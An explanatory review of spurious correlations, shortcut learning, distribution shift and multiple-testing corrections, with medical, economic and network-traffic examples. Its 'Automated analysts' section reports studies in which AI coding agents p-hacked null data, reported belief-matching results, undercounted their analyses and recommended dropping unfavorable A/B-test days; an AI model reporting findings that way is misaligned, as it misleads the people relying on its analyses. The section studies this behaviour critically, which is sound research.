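# Spurious correlation and brittleness in machine-learning pattern detection in complex systems

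## What a misleading pattern is and why it breaks

In machine learning, a developer builds software by supplying examples and letting a training procedure find patterns in them. Each example usually comes with the right answer, called a label, and training adjusts the model so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. A pattern can help the model match the labels even if it has little to do with the task. It may be a coincidence, a by-product of how the examples were gathered, or something that was true only at the time. Models that rely on such patterns do well in tests that resemble their training but fail when conditions change.

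*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) retells an often-cited case in which a model has to tell cows from camels in photographs. The cows are mostly on grass and the camels mostly on sand. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 1,000 training photographs, half of each animal, and that the background matches the label in 950 of them. The developer wants the model to use the animal's shape, but shape matches the label in only 900, because some animals are far away or half hidden and the software misreads them. A rule based on background therefore scores 95%, while one based on shape scores 90%. A developer who compares scores keeps the background rule, and training tends to favor the same rule because it also goes by the score.

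Now a customer uses the model in a region where both animals graze on the same mixed land, and the background agrees with the label only half the time. The background rule scores 50%, no better than guessing, while the shape rule still scores 90%. On 1,000 new photographs, that is 500 errors compared with 100. This weakness was not visible in the overall training score, but it was visible in the training set's 50 exceptions, all of which the background rule got wrong. The background rule would still have beaten the shape rule if agreement had fallen only to 92%, but at 10% it would have done far worse than guessing.

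The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, an association in the data that does not reflect the relation the user wants the model to learn and that may vanish or reverse elsewhere. The background rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that rests on a spurious correlation and scores well on data like the training data. The animal's shape is the core feature, the part of the input that carries the relation the user wants. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change in conditions that a user would expect the model to withstand. A model that loses 45 points when the cows are on sand is brittle, but failing on photographs taken in complete darkness does not count as brittleness because nobody would expect the model to handle them.

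*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the same distinction in terms of information. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, so P(label | core, spurious) differs from P(label | core). When the model is in use, the two probabilities are equal because the spurious part adds no information. The cow example fits this definition, since a background that agrees with the label half the time is noise. But the definition is narrower than common usage, because it excludes a cue whose agreement drops to 70% or flips to 10%. Such a cue still carries information, and a model that relies on it as before will still do badly.

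More complex systems than an animal sorter have the same problem. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies AI agents, which are language models that can use outside tools such as a web search or a program interpreter. In training, factual questions came with particular formatting and usually needed a search, while mathematics questions needed the interpreter. The agent learned which tool each kind of question needed, but it also learned to associate the formatting with searching. When the experimenters added that formatting to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

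Researchers also speak of a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s as able to read, count and do sums by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports that when Hans was asked to tap the number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if he didn't. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he couldn't. His cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 and deliberately withheld the cue until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Weaker tests had misled earlier observers. With smaller blinders, it was often unclear whether the horse could see the questioner, and anyone who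 counted the unclear trials as blind ones would have found him right about half the time.

### Where misleading patterns come from

Some misleading patterns arise by chance, because any limited sample contains coincidences. Bell and Wang give the example of the phase of the moon and air quality, which line up in one sample but not in a new one. More data helps with these patterns, because a given coincidence tends to fade as cases accumulate.

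Other misleading patterns come from the way people collected or labelled the data. Bell and Wang describe a model that Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the edge of the picture. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different positions, so the token was a clue to the hospital and thus to how common pneumonia was there. The hospital is a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the outcome and so makes them correlate. Labels can mislead in a similar way. ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, labels a picture of an angler holding a tench as "tench", because each picture gets one label and none of the 1,000 labels is for anglers. Anything that tends to appear in pictures of anglers then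 correlates with the label "tench".

Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce this kind of error. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives the example of a million-dollar competition in 2017 to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The organisers' scans came from people who met criteria that included being a smoker and having had no recent pneumonia. A winning model therefore had little training in distinguishing cancer from other lung problems, and ten times as many scans from people who met the same criteria would not change that.

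Some patterns hold in the world as well as in the dataset, but models that rely on them can still fail. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call these patterns world-induced, as opposed to sampling-induced. Waterbirds do spend more time on water than landbirds, so a model that sorts birds by background will usually be right, but it can misclassify a landbird beside a pond. The survey also mentions models that predicted product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing from sensor data and relied on production speed when they should have used the forces applied to the metal. Speed and quality may well stay correlated as long as the factory runs as it did when the data were recorded. Some of these correlations last for centuries, and others only as long as one policy or treatment protocol. Adding more records from the same period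 only makes a temporary correlation look more reliable.

The literature does not always separate these sources. Steinmann and colleagues exclude chance by assuming that sampling introduces no random error. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, classify random sampling noise under selection bias, alongside the over-representation of some groups in a dataset. This grouping is unhelpful for deciding what to do next, because a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias.

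### Why complex systems are hard

A complex system, such as a climate, an economy or a hospital, has many interacting parts, and its behaviour involves feedback and changes over time. All the sources of error above occur in complex systems, and several features of these systems make the errors harder to see.

Many variables in an economy, such as hiring, house prices, fuel sales and tax receipts, tend to rise and fall together, so a model can score nearly as well with one as with another, regardless of which one affects the outcome. *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* describes the same difficulty in ecology, where variables that share a driver can appear to affect each other, and a variable that predicts well may merely correlate with a hidden cause. For example, models that include both rainfall and people's immunity explain malaria's patterns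 better than models with rainfall alone, so a rainfall-only model presumably attributes some of the effect of immunity to rain. Experiments could often settle such questions, but ecologists can seldom run them on a whole ecosystem, and economists can seldom run them on an economy.

Feedback changes the relations between variables over time. *Why would associations between cardiometabolic risk factors and depressive symptoms be linear?* illustrates this with an example from the ecologist George Sugihara and his colleagues. A pond contains water fleas, small fish that eat the fleas, and larger fish that eat the small ones. When the fleas increase, the small fish have more food and multiply. The larger fish then multiply too and reduce the number of small fish, and by that time the fleas may have increased or decreased. A model trained on the early weeks would learn that fleas and small fish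 increase together. Later, one could rise while the other falls, even with the same animals and no outside disturbance.

Data from complex systems contain few independent repetitions of the same event. Ten years of daily economic records make about 3,650 rows but may contain only one recession. The rows from that recession share its cause, government and oil price, so they are closer to one observation than to several hundred. If a variable separates those rows from the rest, the evidence for it comes from only one recession.

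The system also changes while people are still collecting the data. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* notes that in health care, the population, how common each disease is, clinical practice and policy all change, whether gradually, abruptly or with the seasons. When a system passes a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it shifts abruptly to a different state, years of records can lose much of their value at once.

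Even a change in how a hospital codes its records can affect a model's performance. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained models year by year to predict deaths in hospital, using the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. Performance worsened with the transition, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters, partly to soften the effect of the new edition. The dates are accurate only to within a year, and other things at the hospital may have changed in the same period, so the new codes are a likely but unproven cause.

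### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two, factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, sorts shifts by which of these factors change.

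In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The night images are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of prevention making an infection rarer without changing how it affects the people who catch it. Suppose that 80% of infected people have a certain cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 100 people in 1,000 are infected, 80 of them cough, as do 90 uninfected people, so someone with the cough has a 47% chance of being infected. If prevention reduces the number of infected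 people to 10 in 1,000, 8 of them cough, as do 99 uninfected people. The chance is then about 7%, and a model that still predicts 47% is badly wrong.

In concept drift, the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), changes while P(X) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting newspaper articles into local and world news. The same article about a flood in Lyon is local news for a newspaper in Lyon and world news for one in Osaka.

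Some of these cause much more trouble than others. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that a change in how common a disease is can be easy to correct for, at least in simple linear models. Concept drift is perhaps the hardest to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, because P(Y | X) is what a model of this type tries to estimate. Concept drift also tends to affect tables of records, which hold much of what people know about economies and hospitals. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders, which alter the relation between inputs and outcome. With images, most of the change is in the inputs, because people label different pictures consistently.

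Real cases rarely fit a single category. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* classifies the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on hospital occupancy models as concept drift, but the change it describes was also in the inputs, because more high-risk patients arrived and people with milder illness stayed away. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that the two can occur together because an unmeasured predictor may affect both the inputs and the outcome. The category can also depend on how much of the input the model uses. Photographs of cows on sand are covariate shift for someone who looks at the whole image, because the inputs are unusual but the correct label is still obvious. If a rule uses only the background, the same photographs are concept drift, because sand now goes with a different label.

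### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. It arises by coincidence or because a third factor influences both variables. On a popular view of causation, one variable causes another if changing the first would change the second. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which correlate because the moon affects both. The correlation is spurious because changing the tide would not change the brightness.

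Still, a model that predicted the tide from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. Prediction only requires that the two keep moving together, which they will as long as the moon drives both and nothing else interferes. If someone installs street lamps beside the light sensor or builds a barrier across the estuary, the forecast fails. Even while the forecast works, the correlation is no use for changing the tide, which is a separate task.

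Machine-learning researchers use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on spurious correlations, 49 sampled at random and 16 often cited by other papers, and found four grounds on which researchers call a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to carry over to new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. The pneumonia model's reliance on the metal token is spurious on all four grounds. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position differs between hospitals, no physician would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

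In other cases, the grounds for calling a pattern misleading conflict. Members of minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so mentions of those groups correlate with abusive text. That correlation is true and stable, but a filter that relies on it will still flag innocent uses of the word "gay". A sign of disease that no radiologist has ever noticed would fail the test of whether humans use the same pattern, but it might be the most valuable thing a model could find.

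Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends. The bird example supports this. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's markings the spurious one. They also reject the idea, which they attribute to Ye and colleagues' definition, that a spurious feature must be a poor predictor. They are right, because in a training set where every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the background would score 100% on that set.

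Of the four grounds, whether the correlation carries over to new data is probably the most useful for judging a model, but it is incomplete until the conditions are specified. No model works under all possible conditions, and a correlation that holds in another city may not hold on another continent. Bell and Wang find that researchers seldom say which conditions they have in mind.

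## How many patterns a large search finds by chance

Chance is the easiest source of misleading patterns to quantify. Suppose a developer compares a hospital's 100 weekly admission counts with 10,000 unrelated variables, and assume for now that the weeks are independent of one another. The usual measure of association is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two variables have no straight-line relation. In a sample of n observations, r for two unrelated variables varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 in this case.

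A significance test converts a correlation r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the variables are unrelated. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. With 100 observations, this requires an r above about 0.20 or below about −0.20, and about 500 of 10,000 unrelated variables (5%) will pass by chance. About 10 will pass a test at the 0.1% level, which requires an r of 0.32 in either direction. The strongest correlation is near √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of variables and n is the number of observations, which gives 0.43 here. This is slightly too high for a search of this size, and a fuller calculation for normally distributed variables gives a typical maximum of about 0.39.

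Models usually combine variables, which makes the problem worse. If the developer takes the ten variables with the strongest chance correlations, flips the sign of those that correlate negatively and averages all ten, the average will correlate with admissions at about 0.76. Over the next 100 weeks, its expected correlation is 0. Comparing the 10,000 variables with one another gives about 50 million pairs, of which about 2.5 million will pass the 5% test.

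The maximum grows slowly with the number of variables and shrinks faster with the number of observations. By the same formula, a million variables would raise it from 0.43 to only 0.53, while 10,000 observations would lower it to 0.04. A large search is therefore most dangerous when observations are scarce, as they usually are for recessions, epidemics and other rare events in complex systems.

Preparing the data can also create correlations between unrelated measurements. Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 to describe this effect in ratios. If three unrelated quantities vary by about the same percentage, dividing the first two by the third gives two ratios that correlate at about 0.5, because a small divisor makes both of them large. Many economic and medical databases hold figures per head, per bed or per dollar, so a search can turn up many such correlations,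 and a larger sample does not remove them.

### Why time series are worse

The calculation so far assumed independent weeks, but in most time series each value resembles the one before it, a property called autocorrelation. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.95. By the usual formula, that is more than six standard errors from 0, and the odds against it arising by chance are many millions to one. Yule still thought it was a fluke. He thought the formula was wrong for such data because it treats 46 successive years as 46 independent draws. Both series fell for most of the period, so each year added little new information.

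Yule illustrated the problem with two identical slow waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is 0. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 or −1. He then drew playing cards to build different types of artificial series, and correlated 600 pairs of ten-value samples from each type. When the values were independent, only one of the 600 correlations was above 0.9 or below −0.9. When each change resembled the previous one, so that the series rose and fell smoothly, over a third were.

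Yule also experimented with series now called random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. Their correlations scattered widely but did not cluster near 1 and −1, and he concluded that they did not definitely tend to mislead. Granger and Newbold (1974) showed in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that such correlations do mislead anyone who applies the standard test. They generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and tested whether one explained the other. The test, at the 5% level, found a relation in 76% of 100 trials. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, it found a relation in 96% of trials.

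As a remedy, Granger and Newbold recommended, with reservations, analysing the changes from one period to the next, because the changes in a random walk are independent. This reduced the false findings to between 2% and 10%. They also cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending from 1947 to 1962, which explained 99% of the variation in levels but none of the variation in yearly changes. However, if one series really does follow another over decades, much of the evidence is in the levels, and short-term noise may hide the relation in the changes. Granger and Newbold suggested building models with both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

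McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, objects that a careful researcher would not be fooled. The errors of a spurious regression are strongly autocorrelated, a clear warning sign that Granger and Newbold also stressed. In McCallum's simulations, a standard correction for autocorrelation brought the rate of false findings close to the correct level. The objection is fair for careful researchers, but a program that ranks 10,000 series by correlation does not examine the errors of each fit unless someone has built in that check.

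A developer can estimate the damage from the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. Let a and b be the lag-one autocorrelations of the two series, meaning the correlation of each series with itself one step earlier. From a variance formula of Maurice Kendall's that Granger and Newbold quote, the effective sample size is

n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

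If both autocorrelations are 0.9, then ab is 0.81, and 100 observations carry as much information as 100 × 0.19 / 1.81, or about 10, independent ones. In a search of 10,000 such series, roughly half would pass a 5% test that assumed 100 independent observations. The strongest correlation would typically be about 0.94, as it would be with 10 independent observations.

If only one of the two series is autocorrelated, ab is 0 and the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. The formula assumes that the influence of past values fades at a steady rate, so it does not fit series with seasons or trends. When both autocorrelations approach 1, as in random walks, the effective sample size approaches 0 and longer records do not help much. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that in Yule's simulations the correlations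 between some independent series did not seem to converge to any value.

### The argument from Ramsey theory

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) make the more sweeping claim that very large databases must contain spurious correlations, whatever the data are about. Their argument rests on Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about patterns that become unavoidable once a collection is large enough. They dispute a 2008 *Wired* essay by Chris Anderson, who argued that with enough data, correlation could replace theory.

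The binary string 01100110 does not contain three equal digits at equal spacing, but adding either a 0 or a 1 to the end creates such a pattern. Every string of nine binary digits contains one, and van der Waerden's theorem extends this result to patterns of any length and to any number of different digits, provided that the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for relations. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Because these theorems hold for every sufficiently large database, including one made by tossing coins, a pattern of this kind can result from the database's size alone.

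Calude and Longo then define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and argue that most correlations are spurious in this sense. They point out that very few possible strings are regular enough for a computer to compress. For example, the chance that a random string of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6% is below 1 in 10^82.

The mathematics is sound, but it guarantees long patterns only in enormous databases. A binary string is certain to contain six equal digits at equal spacing only once it has 1,132 digits. For 30 equal digits, it must have more than 15 billion, according to a result Elwyn Berlekamp proved in 1968. Calude and Longo cite a general upper bound on the length needed, which is a tower of five 2s, each the exponent of the one before, with the pattern's length plus 9 at the top. No computer could store a string that long. Chance produces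 the same patterns in much shorter strings. A random binary string of about 176,000 digits will contain, on average, one run of 30 equal digits at equal spacing, so the pattern is likely to appear by chance in data almost 100,000 times smaller than the theorem needs to guarantee it.

As Calude and Longo acknowledge, the theorems also don't specify which pattern will appear, so the guaranteed group may consist of variables that are uncorrelated with one another. Among 10,000 unrelated variables, about 95% of pairs are not significantly correlated at the 5% level, and a handful of mutually uncorrelated variables is enough to satisfy Ramsey's theorem. Nobody would mistake such a group for a discovery. The claim that most correlations are spurious has a different weakness, because it assumes that every string of digits is equally likely. Hospital records are far from random. They repeat the same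 diagnoses, seasons and patients, and they compress well.

The multiple-testing calculation is more useful than Ramsey theory for judging a real search. From the actual numbers of variables and observations, it gives the number of false findings to expect and how strong they will look. Ramsey theory supports the more general point that no database is large enough for its size alone to make its patterns trustworthy.

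### Automated analysts

Time used to limit how many analyses a person could try. AI agents that write and run their own code have largely removed that limit. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had each agent fit 100 versions of an analysis and choose one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. They gave the agents opposing beliefs, for instance about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and the agents tended to report results that matched their assigned beliefs. A smaller gap between the two sides' results remained after the experimenters shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relation. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, so a reader who saw only the final analysis would have had little reason to object.

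The effect of assigned beliefs may not hold for newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reproduced it with the model family that Miao and colleagues had used, but not with two newer models. The newer agents still searched for significant results. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect, each with 2,000 participants and outcomes such as earnings, debt and health measured at 6 and 12 months. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, participants and statistical model. Across about 100 such datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A test chosen in advance would have found one about 5% of the time.

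The wording of the request surely contributed, since asking for a compelling finding encourages a search. But people do make such requests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help companies compare two versions of a product on live users. In some sessions, the agent recommended dropping the readings from unfavorable days. Agents also reach different conclusions when nobody pushes them towards a result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed about as much as human research teams do.

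### How to rule out chance

The first step is to count every variable, model, setting, time window and data-exclusion rule the developer tried. With 20 independent tests of unrelated variables, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% significance level is 64%. Keeping a log is easy if it starts before the search does, but the log can still omit analyses that belong in the count. If an analyst stopped after finding a promising pattern among teenagers but would otherwise have tried adults, the analysis of adults counts even though it was never run. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents' own counts are unreliable for this reason. One agent counted 26 analyses in a study of minimum wages. When the researchers reran it on versions of the same data with the treatment shuffled, the count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

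The developer then makes the test stricter to account for the number of variables tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 10,000 variables the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%, but it also misses more true correlations. With 100 observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to pass. A single test at the 5% threshold would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about 86% of the time, while the corrected test would detect it about 6% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 310 observations.

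Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The developer accepts that some share of the reported findings, say 10%, will be false on average. In Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure, the developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 0.10 × k / m, where m is the number of tests. The developer then finds the largest p-value below its limit and reports that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value.

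Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 variables have a real and strong relation to the outcome. The plain 5% test would produce about 595 findings, 495 of them false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would produce about 111, including 11 false ones. That share of false findings is usually acceptable for choosing what to study next, but too high if each finding leads straight to a treatment or a trade. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence between them. A version that holds for every kind of dependence makes the p-value limits almost ten times stricter for 10,000 tests.

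Both corrections assume that the uncorrected p-values are right. Yule's correlation between marriages and deaths would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests, because its uncorrected p-value was far too small.

Shuffling lets a developer check a result without a formula for the p-value. The developer randomly reassigns the outcomes to the records, which breaks any real relation, then repeats the whole search and notes the strongest correlation. After 1,000 shuffles, the developer knows how strong the best correlation tends to be when no real relation exists. In the hospital example, about half the shuffles would produce a maximum of 0.39 or more, so a maximum of 0.39 in the real data would be unremarkable. This method accounts for overlapping variables, and it works even when a search is too complicated for its comparisons to be counted. Gunsilius and colleagues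 used it to test agents. They shuffled who had received the treatment in data from two published experiments, and in a third they added a treatment that never happened. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

The main drawback of shuffling is computing time, since 1,000 shuffles require 1,000 searches. Each shuffled run must also repeat every step that used the outcome, such as choosing variables, or the real result will look stronger than it is. Shuffling also fails when the records are not interchangeable. If a developer shuffles the weeks of an autocorrelated series, its slow rises and falls disappear, and the real series will look exceptional beside the shuffled ones even if it is unrelated to any other series. Shuffling doesn't reveal that the correlation between Pearson's ratios is spurious either, because the paired ratios no longer share a divisor after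 shuffling.

For time series, the developer can use surrogates, which are artificial series with the same autocorrelation as the original. A common method breaks the series into waves of different lengths, keeps the size of each wave, shifts each one by a random amount and adds them back together. The result drifts and swings much like the original but has no connection with the other variables. The method relies on the series behaving the same way throughout, so its surrogates are a poor match for a series with a trend or a sudden lasting change. A record that covers only two or three slow swings may contain too little information for any surrogate method to be reliable.

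Gunsilius and colleagues propose another method for agents. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and measure how much more often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis happens to look significant. They then raise the p-value accordingly. In the simulated trials, this reduced false findings from 98% to 5%. But it took 640 reruns for each dataset, and in 19 of 99 cases the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method gave no estimate. The correction can also miss real effects. In simulations where the program did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test, with 240 reruns, detected it 49% of the time.

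The most convincing check is to fix the analysis and run it once on data not used in the search. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with the analyses that their agents had chosen. On new data with no effect, the same analyses gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time, so the tests were sound and the false findings came from choosing among analyses.

A developer who tests several findings on held-out data still has to correct for the number of tests, because about 25 of 500 chance correlations will pass a second test at the 5% level. Holding data back also weakens the search. A single test detects a true correlation of 0.3 about 86% of the time with 100 observations, but about 56% of the time with 50. A developer can use held-out data only once, because repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes makes those data part of the search.

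New data do little to test a pattern if they come from the same circumstances as the old data, such as the same recession, or if they contain leakage, which is information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. Data from a later period are a better test, but they only cover that period's conditions. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from search terms chosen out of about 50 million candidates, and its estimates went wrong after it had been in use for some time.

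## Checking the data for confounding, proxy labels and leakage

A pattern can pass every test for chance and still be useless if it comes from the way people collected, labelled or processed the data. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the pattern, because the new records contain it too.

The pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues' *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). In that study, 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. Increasing the number of Mount Sinai X-rays from 1,000 to 100,000 would shrink the margin of error on the 34.2% from about 3 percentage points to 0.3. It would not close the gap with the NIH, because the two hospitals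 treat different patients and record illnesses differently. A model that uses the hospital as a clue therefore looks more trustworthy as the dataset grows.

### Confounding by collection

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

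Much of the 0.931 came from the difference between the hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the two-hospital dataset but only about 20% of the others. A rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore has an AUC of

0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set. When they scored the network on each hospital separately, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was not a drop from its performance within either hospital. The 0.931 overstated how well the network recognised pneumonia, because about three-quarters of the comparisons behind that figure were between X-rays from different hospitals.

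The researchers then varied the gap in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the training hospitals is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

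The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal token was one of its clues, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department in all 6,254 X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

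These results suggest that a developer can check the data before training the real model by trying to predict the label without the part of the data that ought to matter. A simple model trained only on the metadata, meaning whatever describes how each record came about, such as the site, device, date, operator and file format, gives a baseline score. With images, the developer can also train a model on regions that cannot contain the answer, such as the border. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a public collection of skin photographs in which colour charts appear only beside benign lesions. A model that saw only the edges of those photographs could beat guessing. For records of an economy or a climate, the date is a good variable to start with, because a model can score well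 just by learning which years were bad.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), a second study by much of the same team, found that metadata predicted fractures better than the images did. It used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. A network given only the images scored 0.78. A model given only hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, scored 0.89. Adding the images did not improve that score.

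Badgeley and colleagues then tested the image network on sets in which the patients without fractures resembled the patients with them:

| How the researchers chose the patients without fractures | AUC of the image network |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

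The last score is no better than guessing. Matching leaves only patients whose doctors were about equally worried, but that does not necessarily make the task too hard. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients in the same way for another team's hip-fracture model, its score stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that a network can detect hip fractures without much help from such clues.

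A priority order is informative because it reflects a doctor's suspicion, but the doctor who reads the model's output already has that suspicion and may count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combined the network's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, so the double counting reduced performance only slightly in this case.

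The same faults occur outside medicine. Network operators use machine learning to identify which application or malicious program produced a stream of encrypted traffic. The contents are unreadable, so the models rely on packet headers, sizes and timing. Researchers often record the training data on a few devices in one place, where an application may always contact the same server. A model can then identify the application by the server's address, but this stops working when the address changes.

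Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for such clues in 19 public datasets without training a classifier. They scored each header field by its mutual information with the label, which is the amount of uncertainty about the label that the field removes. Raw mutual information overrates fields with many different values. A serial number that is unique to each packet removes all uncertainty about the labels in the dataset and has no value for new packets. Wang and colleagues therefore used an adjusted score:

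AMI = (I − E) / (max(H_field, H_label) − E)

Here I is the mutual information, E is its average after random shuffling, and H_field and H_label are the entropies (total uncertainties) of the field and the label. The serial number scores 0 because shuffling does not change its mutual information. Addresses and port numbers ranked near the top for all three tasks: identifying virtual private network (VPN) traffic, malware and ordinary applications.

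To see whether the high-ranking fields mattered, Wang and colleagues randomised the addresses and ports in six of the datasets and retrained a classifier. Accuracy fell in all six, by between 1 and 14 percentage points. They report that blanking out the server name also lowered accuracy, but in their own results accuracy rose in three of the six datasets. They trained and tested each classifier within a single dataset, so the experiments show that classifiers use addresses and ports, but not how badly they would do on another network. The TCP window size, which sets how much data a device will accept at once, gives more direct evidence of fragility. Its distribution for the same applications differed greatly between a fast, stable connection and a slow, unreliable one, while packet lengths hardly changed.

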